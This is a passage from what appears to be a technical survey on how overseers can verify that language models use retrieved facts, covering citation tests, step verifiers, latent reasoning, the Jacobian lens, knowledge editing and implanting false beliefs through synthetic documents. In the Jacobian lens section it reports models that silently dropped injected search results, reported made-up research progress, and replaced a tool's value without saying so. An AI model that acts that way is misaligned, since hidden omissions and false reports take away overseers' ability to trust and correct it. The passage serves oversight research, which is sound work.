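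*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) uses a method closer to SelfCite. It combines rewards for correct answers and correct citations with a smaller "context-utility" reward, which a frozen copy of the original model calculates from log-probabilities. It scores the output as a whole, so it doesn't identify which citation was wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a penalty. During training, a program would copy words from the model's answer into an uncited passage, ask the question again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. The penalty needs no judge and discourages word matching. They haven't tried it. A model could also learn to resist planted words while still citing documents for facts it remembered.

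### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published planting or value-swap tests of citations from current frontier models. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates commercial research agents, but it checks whether their links work and whether the linked pages are relevant and support the claims. Jeripity Venkata's conflict test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it measured their answers, not their citations. The largest model in the experiments here is Command R+, from 2024.

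The results of such tests are hard to predict. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but the largest was also far more likely to mention a conflict between its source and its memory.

Both tests require only control over the model's documents, not access to its internals. A company could run the value-swap test on its warranty assistant by changing the warranty period throughout the documents, including their titles, and then asking how long the warranty lasts. If it asked whether a device is covered instead, mistakes in date arithmetic could affect the result.

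## Checking the step from retrieved facts to conclusion

The value-swap test can show that a warranty assistant took the two-year term from its documents. But the assistant can still add the years incorrectly or compare two dates the wrong way round, so an overseer also has to check how it used the term.

### Reciting the evidence and still answering wrongly

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use evidence they can find. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, then put unrelated essays between them. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

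In a separate run, the researchers told the model to repeat the evidence and the question exactly, and counted any difference as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then moved the spaces in front of the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other, and accuracy fell by up to 20%. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle but masked it, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question:

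| Task | Llama, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | −50.0 points | 66.0% | −34.0 points |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Distraction can't explain these losses, because the long version differed from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, which exposes models to some positions in a text more than others.

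"Perfect retrieval" is slightly too strong a description, because a model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to retrieve it when solving the problem. In one example, the problem stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it said it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. It is hard to tell whether the model failed to retrieve the value from its own writing or failed to use it.

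The larger commercial models in the study did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost no points on the addition task but lost 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

The remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then give it only the recited text and the question in a new prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It raised GPT-4o's scores on a set of long-document questions by up to 4 points. Like Selection-Inference, it gives the overseer a short record of everything from the documents that went into the new prompt. The method works only if the model recites accurately. Du and colleagues left the smaller models out of the long-document test because failed recitations lowered their scores.

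### Whether the documents were enough

When a model answers wrongly, an overseer needs to know whether the documents it was given could have supported a correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

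The receipt and the warranty sheet together are sufficient to answer the warranty question. The receipt alone is not sufficient, nor is the receipt with two sheets that give different terms and don't say which products they cover. This standard is stricter than the test Yuan and colleagues used for agent memory, which required only one relevant entry.

An overseer can apply the test without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 pairs of questions and contexts. If someone does know the correct answer, the label helps to explain each result:

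| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | The model may have used the documents or its memory | Probably a failure of use |
| Insufficient context | The model guessed or had an unrecorded input | The search probably missed something |

The models answered some questions wrongly even when the context was sufficient, and usually did so more often than they declined to answer. In some cases, they failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In others, the document and the reference answer disagreed, so the model may have used the document properly.

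With insufficient context, the stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. The rest includes lucky guesses, a particular problem for questions like the warranty one, where a random guess would be right half the time. Sometimes the documents supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the remainder from memory.

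The models also declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. If a search finds only the receipt, a model could therefore answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

Withholding every answer when the context is insufficient would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the sufficiency label and the model's confidence, and withheld the answers it rated most likely to be wrong. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the answers the model still gave.

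A sufficient context can still be false. If the assistant retrieves an outdated sheet with a three-year term, the test will label the context sufficient, and a correct calculation from it will give the wrong answer.

### Verifying each step as the model writes it

A sufficiency label applies to the whole question, so it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. An overseer can look for the error by checking whether each written step is entailed by the statements it relies on. A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the statements are. For example, "The warranty lasts two years from purchase" and "the customer bought the device on 3 March 2024" entail that the warranty ends on 3 March 2026, but not that the customer registered the device.

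Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, built a verifier that checks a model's steps during generation. Each step has to be a triple, meaning two things and a relation between them, such as "X2 – warranty term – two years". The method works as follows:

1. The model writes one triple.
2. The verifier reads the question, the documents and all the steps so far, and either accepts the new step or assigns it an error type.
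3. If there is an error, the verifier explains it and suggests a correction, and the model tries again, up to three times.
4. The model continues from the accepted step until it reaches an answer.

The verifier checks for four types of error in a fixed order. Procedural errors are loops and steps that don't connect to earlier ones. Attribution errors involve something that isn't in the documents. Logical errors connect the right things with the wrong relation. Final-answer errors occur when sound steps lead to the wrong answer.

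Kwon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the verifier, using about 11,500 correct and deliberately corrupted examples. They tested it with five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions that required several facts. Each question came with ten passages, including all those needed to answer it. The verifier raised average accuracy by 8.8 points. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, which supports using a separate checker.

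This was a favourable test because the researchers had removed questions for which they couldn't find a complete chain of evidence, up to 14% of one set, and had trained the verifier on questions from the same three collections. The verifier also suggests corrections, so some of the gain may come from a specially trained model helping to solve the problem.

*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks facts in longer, free-form reasoning. After each paragraph, one call to a checking model extracts the factual claims that matter to the question. A program searches for documents using each claim and the original question. A second call corrects any errors with the smallest possible edit, and the reasoning model continues from the edited text.

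The timing of a check matters because later steps build on earlier ones. In one example, a model named the wrong film director and then gave that person's date of birth. A check at the end corrected the name but left the date of birth unchanged. Correcting the name before the model looks for the date avoids this.

CheckRLM can expose facts that the model recalled from its weights, since it checks claims whether or not they came from a document. But an overseer should keep the unedited text along with the corrected version. Otherwise the record will contain a correct fact where the model had written a false one, and nobody will know that the model recalled it incorrectly.

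### The warranty question, step by step

Suppose the model has the receipt and the warranty sheet but writes down the one-year term that it learned in training:

| Written step | Do the documents support it? | Does it follow from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the device on 3 March 2024 | Yes | It is a starting fact |
| The warranty lasts one year | No, the sheet gives two | It is a starting fact |
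| Cover ended on 3 March 2025 | No | Yes |
| 1 April 2026 is later, so the device is not covered | The dates must be compared | Yes |

The final answer is correct, so an overseer who judges only the answer will approve it. SAFE should stop the model at the second step, because "one year" isn't in the documents. CheckRLM should find the sheet and change "one" to "two". Either way, the model would then calculate an expiry date of 3 March 2026 and give the same answer for the right reason.

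Now suppose the model gets both facts right but writes "1 April 2026 is before 3 March 2026, so the device is covered." CheckRLM is designed to correct facts using documents, and no document compares these two dates, so it could easily miss the mistake. SAFE requires the documents to support everything in a triple, but neither document contains the correct expiry date, 3 March 2026, so a strict verifier might reject it. For steps like these, a short program that does date arithmetic uses less compute and is more reliable than either.

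*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies similar checks to search agents, which alternate between searching, reading and reasoning. Its method, VERITAS, tests whether the agent's reasoning matches the information it just retrieved, and whether its next search and final answer match that reasoning. In one case, the Search-R1 agent reasoned about parapsychology and real-time media, then answered "reality television", which its reasoning did not justify.

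Search-R1's searches mostly matched its reasoning. Most apparent mismatches were cases where the agent hadn't explained its next search. The researchers don't consider this unfaithful, so an overseer who counts missing explanations as contradictions would overstate how often the agent is unfaithful.

In the warranty example, the reasoning contradicts the retrieved sheet but matches the answer, so comparing each pair separately shows where the error occurred. If the model had written "two years" while relying on one year internally, all of these checks would pass.

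### Combining facts without writing them down

Checking a model's written steps is most useful when the model has to write them to reach the answer. Whether it must depends on how well it can do latent reasoning, which means combining facts inside the network without writing the intermediate steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this step with invented facts, so that a model couldn't have memorised the combined answer. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts in separate documents. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models knew the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

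One possible reason is the order of the layers. A model runs through its layers once for each token, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that supplies Hay's birthplace. The researchers trained the first type of fact into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second type into later ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that the model represents "Hay" in one form as an answer and needs a different form to look up facts about Hay.

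The models could combine the facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B could also sometimes combine them when only one was invented. For example, it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, and it could recall only about 65% of the real facts they required.

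Newer models do much better with facts from ordinary training. To say which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall 86 and then radon. On a varied set of such questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly with two facts and 34% with three, but was close to chance with four. GPT-4 scored 9.7% with two facts and 3.9% with three. Gemini's prompts included filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question, and without it the model's two-fact and three-fact scores were 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores may also be too high, because users can't switch off its reasoning and some of it may have been hidden.

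*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that models trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, could barely combine two facts given in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and linked another person to each of them, for example by stating that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

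| Model | Where the facts were | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, including GPT-4o | Both fine-tuned, in separate documents | Chance |
| Llama 3 8B | One fine-tuned, one from ordinary training | About 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Both from ordinary training | 60% |
| Allen-Zhu's largest models | Both in the prompt | About 50%, where chance is 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | In tables in the prompt, with the problem repeated | 100% |

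These results are consistent with one another. Facts learned separately in fine-tuning are the hardest to combine, which also matters when developers edit facts in a model's weights. Facts in the prompt are easier to combine, but a model still has to learn how. Allen-Zhu's models were trained on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B and weren't trained to follow instructions. Larger models with more training can combine facts in the prompt, and models released since Gemini 3 Pro may well be able to combine more of them.

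Balesni and colleagues warn that neither the failures they found nor the successes others found are enough to determine how far an overseer can rely on written reasoning. For the warranty question, both facts are in the context and the calculation is short, so a current model could probably answer without writing out any steps. Any steps it did write could then describe how someone might solve the problem rather than how the model solved it.

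### Reading unwritten steps with the Jacobian lens

If a model combines facts internally, an overseer with access to its activations can look for the intermediate result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

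A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it shows how a small change to each number in an activation vector would change each number in the network's final activations. The researchers compute it in three steps:

1. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change at position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later one, t′.
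3. They average the results over positions and texts to get one matrix for the layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

To read a new activation h_ℓ, they calculate

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ),

where norm rescales the vector and W_U converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The average matters because a single text would mix what an activation generally makes the model say with how the model happens to use it in that text. Computing the matrices takes many backward passes, but reading an activation afterwards takes little computation.

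**Unspoken intermediate concepts.** The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued with 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, and the answer changed to 6.

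On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, as they should if the model works out the animal first. This suggests that the swaps weren't just changing the answer directly, which could happen if the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction.

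For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed a longer sequence, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. An overseer who saw only the answer, 49, would have no written steps to check.

**Fabricated search results.** In a safety test, Opus 4.5 chose to search for recent research on the internals of neural networks. The tester returned invented results about Anthropic closing its team in that field and releasing unsafe models. Opus 4.5 didn't mention these results and reported made-up research progress instead. As the model read the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to control it through text it reads.

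Comparing a search log with Opus 4.5's answer would have shown that the model received the results but didn't use them. The lens also points to suspicion as a likely reason. But this was a single case, and the researchers didn't alter those activations to test whether the suspicion caused the omission.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when a tool returned an incorrect value. It used the correct value instead and didn't disclose the change. The lens showed "secret" just after the tool's output. The correct value is an unrecorded input, and the lens doesn't identify where that value came from.

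### What the lens can miss

A word can appear in the lens even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it or continuing the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language and author the model named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Because the lens readings were similar in all three cases, only the swap showed which outputs depended on "Spanish".

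The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers for line length. The numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads, and warn that well-practised misconduct might bypass them too.

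The lens reads only concepts that are single tokens, and it doesn't show how they relate to each other. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing which animal has eight legs. Some readings make no sense to the researchers.

Published criticism mostly accepts that models store intermediate results in a form that many parts of the network can read, and an outside team has reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Critics question how precisely the lens finds those results. Its directions are approximate, so swapping one concept for another can leave part of the old concept behind and disturb other concepts. Nobody has established how often the lens gives false positives on ordinary text. The critics therefore consider the lens more useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is doing than for confirming them.

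For the warranty question, an overseer would want to know whether the model used "one" or "two" years, but the method is weak on small numbers. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of questions, swapping countries worked most reliably and swapping number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the representations that the lens reads, or represent them in directions that don't match the words. An overseer who didn't see "one" in the lens therefore couldn't rule out that the model had used the one-year term.

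## Editing a fact to see whether conclusions change with it

An overseer who can't find the one-year term in the activations can try changing it. Knowledge editing alters what a model treats as true, usually by changing its weights. The overseer can test retrieval and use by changing one stored fact, asking the model for that fact, and then asking for something that follows from it.

In the hard case, the model correctly answers no but relies on a remembered one-year term instead of the warranty sheet. The value-swap test would change the sheet, but an edit could change the remembered term to three years instead of the sheet. A model that uses the sheet will still answer no, while one that uses its memory will calculate an expiry date of 3 March 2027 and answer yes, showing that memory was the unrecorded input.

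This works only if the edit applies wherever the model uses the fact. Suppose the edit changes the reply to "How long is the warranty?" but the model still uses one year to work out coverage. It would answer no again, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the model had used the sheet.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

The best-known early method is ROME, or rank-one model editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a multilayer perceptron as a store of keys and values. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, write the perceptron as

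MLP(x) = W f(Uᵀx),

where x is the activation vector, U and W are weight matrices, and f is a simple non-linear function. The intermediate result, k = f(Uᵀx), is the key. W turns it into a value, Wk, which the perceptron adds to the network's running total. When a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key at the end of "Space Needle" should return a value that makes "Seattle" more likely.

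To change the city, ROME takes the key for the subject, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the new city as likely as possible, and updates the matrix:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Multiplying both sides by k\* makes the fraction equal 1 and gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the old key now returns the new value. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other keys share, which should protect other facts.

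A badly scaled denominator in the update formula can make the change to the model's weights enormous. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit a model so that it placed China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Earlier work had traced such collapses to edits whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how MEMIT differs from ROME. ROME disturbs existing keys as little as possible while requiring Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. MEMIT allows small errors on the new facts and minimises those errors together with the disturbance to existing keys, so it can solve for a whole batch at once.

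Both methods edit facts in one direction. Changing how a model completes "Tim Cook is CEO of" and how it completes "The CEO of Apple is" requires separate edits, so even a simple restatement of a fact may not change when the fact is edited.

### Where a fact appears to be and where editing works

The choice of which layer ROME edits came from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method adds noise to the subject's tokens until the model no longer predicts the answer. It then copies clean activations back in at one position and a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring the early and middle layers recovered the most probability.

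Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. They tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

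The 94.7% is probably not informative about most layers. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation may come from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

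Many layers may store the same fact, and an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. So a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally retrieves the fact from the edited layer.

Benz and colleagues give two examples from GPT-2 XL that add to the doubt. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. They also changed Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. "South" became the top prediction at layer 42 in the original model, but after the edit "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. These are single cases that demonstrate a software tool, but they point to a problem for the experiment, which is that a model may process an edited fact differently from the original.

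### Asking for what follows

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects, and introduced a test for them called RippleEdits. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates it by giving the musician Prince a new sibling:

| Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The new sibling's profession |
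| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The new sibling, because Prince founded it |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | The new sibling, because this is Prince's full name |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

In the original tests, simply putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than methods that changed the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical consequences as the hardest category. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also conclude that Prince is that person's sibling.

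*MQuAKE* (2023) uses longer chains. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes one part of the dataset as having 3,000 cases that link two, three or four facts, and another as having 1,868 cases with a single edit each. Each case has three wordings of its question. When the researchers applied real-world changes, such as a new head of state, to GPT-J, every method except fine-tuning made the model recall the new facts almost perfectly. On questions that required another step, accuracy fell well below that of the unedited model. Letting the edited model write out its steps recovered much of the lost accuracy, while making more edits at once increased the loss.

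Writing out the steps improved the model's answers, which suggests that the edited fact was available but the model couldn't combine it with others internally. Balesni and colleagues found the same weakness when models had learned the facts from separate fine-tuning documents and had to reason without writing out the steps, so the editing method isn't necessarily the cause.

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They ablated connections between components one at a time and kept those that mattered for an answer, which together form a circuit. They then changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and found a different kind of failure. When asked for either the official currency or the capital of Mugler's home country, the model answered "China".

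Before the edit, an attention head that carries information to the final position extracted the currency or the capital, but after the edit it extracted "China". The edited fact had reached the end of the computation but had replaced the second step instead of serving as its input. Edits could also change the answers to other questions. After an edit that made "Intel" the answer to one question, the model also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server.

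Yao and colleagues also noticed that the original model gave the second-step answer even when they removed the words that referred to the first step. If the model links Mugler directly to a currency, it may never have used the home country, and we shouldn't expect an edit to the country to change the answer.

An overseer therefore has to look at which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose a developer changes the remembered warranty term from one year to three, and asks, without any documents, when cover ends for a device bought on 3 March 2024:

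| Answer | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | The new term reached the calculation |
| 3 March 2025 | The edit changed only the direct answer, or the model has a separate link to the old conclusion |
| "Three years" | The edited fact replaced the calculation |

### Editing the lookup or the readout

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier results depend on which kind of location researchers look for. Recalling a fact takes two stages. Perceptrons first look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the activations. Later components then read out the part needed to answer the question. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it tends to pick out these later components. Editing them could leave the original sport in the activations, where the model might still retrieve it to answer another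 question.

To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the perceptrons in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in the places that tracing picked out. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

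In training, the model had to complete a sentence about the athlete's sport. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree, with accuracy more than 40% higher than the alternatives. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after tracing-based edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits. After tracing-based edits, probes could also still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

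The advantage was much smaller when the edit changed every player of one sport to golf. The retraining test was informative only for the individual athletes, because in the other tasks the old facts came back either too easily or hardly at all. A multiple-choice question also tests the same fact in a new format, rather than a conclusion drawn from it. Even so, the probe results show how an edit could mislead an overseer. The model would state the new warranty term when asked, while the old one remained in its activations and could still affect the coverage calculation.

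### Training a model on the consequences

Several newer methods try to make conclusions change along with the fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, train a model on questions that it can answer only by using the new fact:

1. Gemini 3 writes a short background story around the fact, such as the appointment of a new chief executive at McDonald's.
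2. The model that will receive the edit suggests related facts it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and combines them into questions. One asks for the slogan of the company that the new executive leads.
3. A copy of the model answers with the story in its context. This copy is the teacher.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

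If c is the story, q the question and r the response, training minimises

D( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE's invented changes. AlphaEdit is a more recent relative of ROME.

| Method | Edited fact, immediate answer | Edited fact, after reasoning | Multi-step question, immediate answer | Multi-step question, after reasoning |
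|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Training on direct questions | 99.8% | 75.5% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Training on multi-step questions | 98.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| The same, with the teacher's written reasoning | – | 97.9% | – | 83.0% |

The gap between 97.6% and 17.6% is the same kind of gap that MQuAKE found in 2023 between recalling an edited fact and drawing conclusions from it. Written reasoning helped the older models use an edited fact, but here it made AlphaEdit perform worse, and even recall of the fact itself fell to 35.5%.

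Many of these invented facts are absurd, such as Japan's official language being Swedish. Gao and colleagues think reasoning gives the model a chance to notice the conflict. In one case, the model recalled an edited marriage, called it "fictional" and went back to what it had learned before. The model kept using realistic updates much more reliably. On questions that needed two or three new facts about invented officials and executives, reasoning raised the accuracy of their method, trained only on final answers, from 71.9% to 99.0%.

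The stories also mattered because, when the teacher received a bare fact, it sometimes noted in its reasoning that it had to go along with the user's claim. A student trained on such reasoning learned to treat the fact as a temporary input.

Other methods have had less thorough tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits the facts along a chain together. On 200 MQuAKE cases with Llama 3 8B, it scored 9.4% higher than the next best method, and 15.8% higher on chains of four facts. The score compares the probability of the new answer with that of the old one, so the model can do well without producing the new answer. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) builds training examples in which a model picks the relevant edit from a supplied text before it reasons. This would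 give an overseer a written record of the edit the model applied.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates cases where the edited fact comes first in the reasoning chain from those where it comes second. It also checks the unedited fact on its own. An overseer could use this design to find which step went wrong when a model fails to reach the right conclusion.

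Training a model on the consequences of an edited fact helps it apply the edit, but makes it harder to test whether the model originally drew its conclusions from that fact. Suppose a developer trains a warranty assistant on coverage questions with a three-year term, and its coverage answers change. The training has worked, but the overseer hasn't learned whether the original model calculated coverage from the term it remembered.

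### Belief depth

A company that updates a model wants the new fact to behave like any other. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call the extent to which it does so belief depth, and measure three properties:

- **Generality.** The model uses the fact in related tasks, including ones several steps away from it.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it or tells it to check its own beliefs.
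- **Internal representation.** The fact looks like an ordinary true statement in the activations.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
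| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The researchers compared three ways of implanting the fact. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they split the description into single claims and applied AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks and other documents that take the fact for granted. They used 40,000 of these documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

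To test the generality of a model's belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The baking temperature affects that budget only by changing how long ovens last. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the 450°F figure, and debate a second model for four turns.

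| Method | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Looks true to a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes, except egregious facts | Often abandoned | Yes, except egregious facts |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly no | No | Mostly no |
| Synthetic documents | Yes, except egregious facts | Yes, except some egregious facts | Yes, except egregious facts |

Prompting passes the tests of use because most tasks give the model no reason to question its instructions. The false temperature is in the context, so the model retrieves and uses it. But the prompt hasn't changed the weights, and the model can return to 350°F when someone tells it to answer from what it knows. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave the false answers to direct questions, but often dropped them once it had to examine its reasoning. In Jeripity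 Venkata's conflict test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also usually dropped the document's false answer when told to use its own knowledge.

A prompted model also has an easier task when warned about false information, because it can find the likely false fact in its prompt. A model trained on synthetic documents doesn't have those documents in its context to check.

The document experiments also separate recall from use. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but did clearly worse on the tests of generality. A developer who checked only whether the model could state the new warranty term would miss this difference.

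The standard probe had learned to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. For a harder test, the researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model with 8 billion parameters and trained adversarial probes to tell all false statements from all true ones. These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever implanting method was used. But after synthetic document training, they missed all the events from after the model's training data and three of the five from before. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves an implanted fact, since the probe may respond to something unusual about the synthetic text.

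Even the best method implanted some facts only partly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when told to criticise a text. An overseer who tested only one of these tasks would misjudge how the model treats the fact. For more plausible facts, longer reasoning didn't help the model recover the truth. Qwen3-32B sometimes recalled that the common advice was 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

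The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because that method changes links between short subjects and objects and isn't designed for descriptions several paragraphs long. The descriptions also state some implications of the fact, so the documents may have taught the model part of what the generality tests measure. The results also exclude the judging model's ambiguous verdicts, and with them some cases where a model didn't answer consistently.

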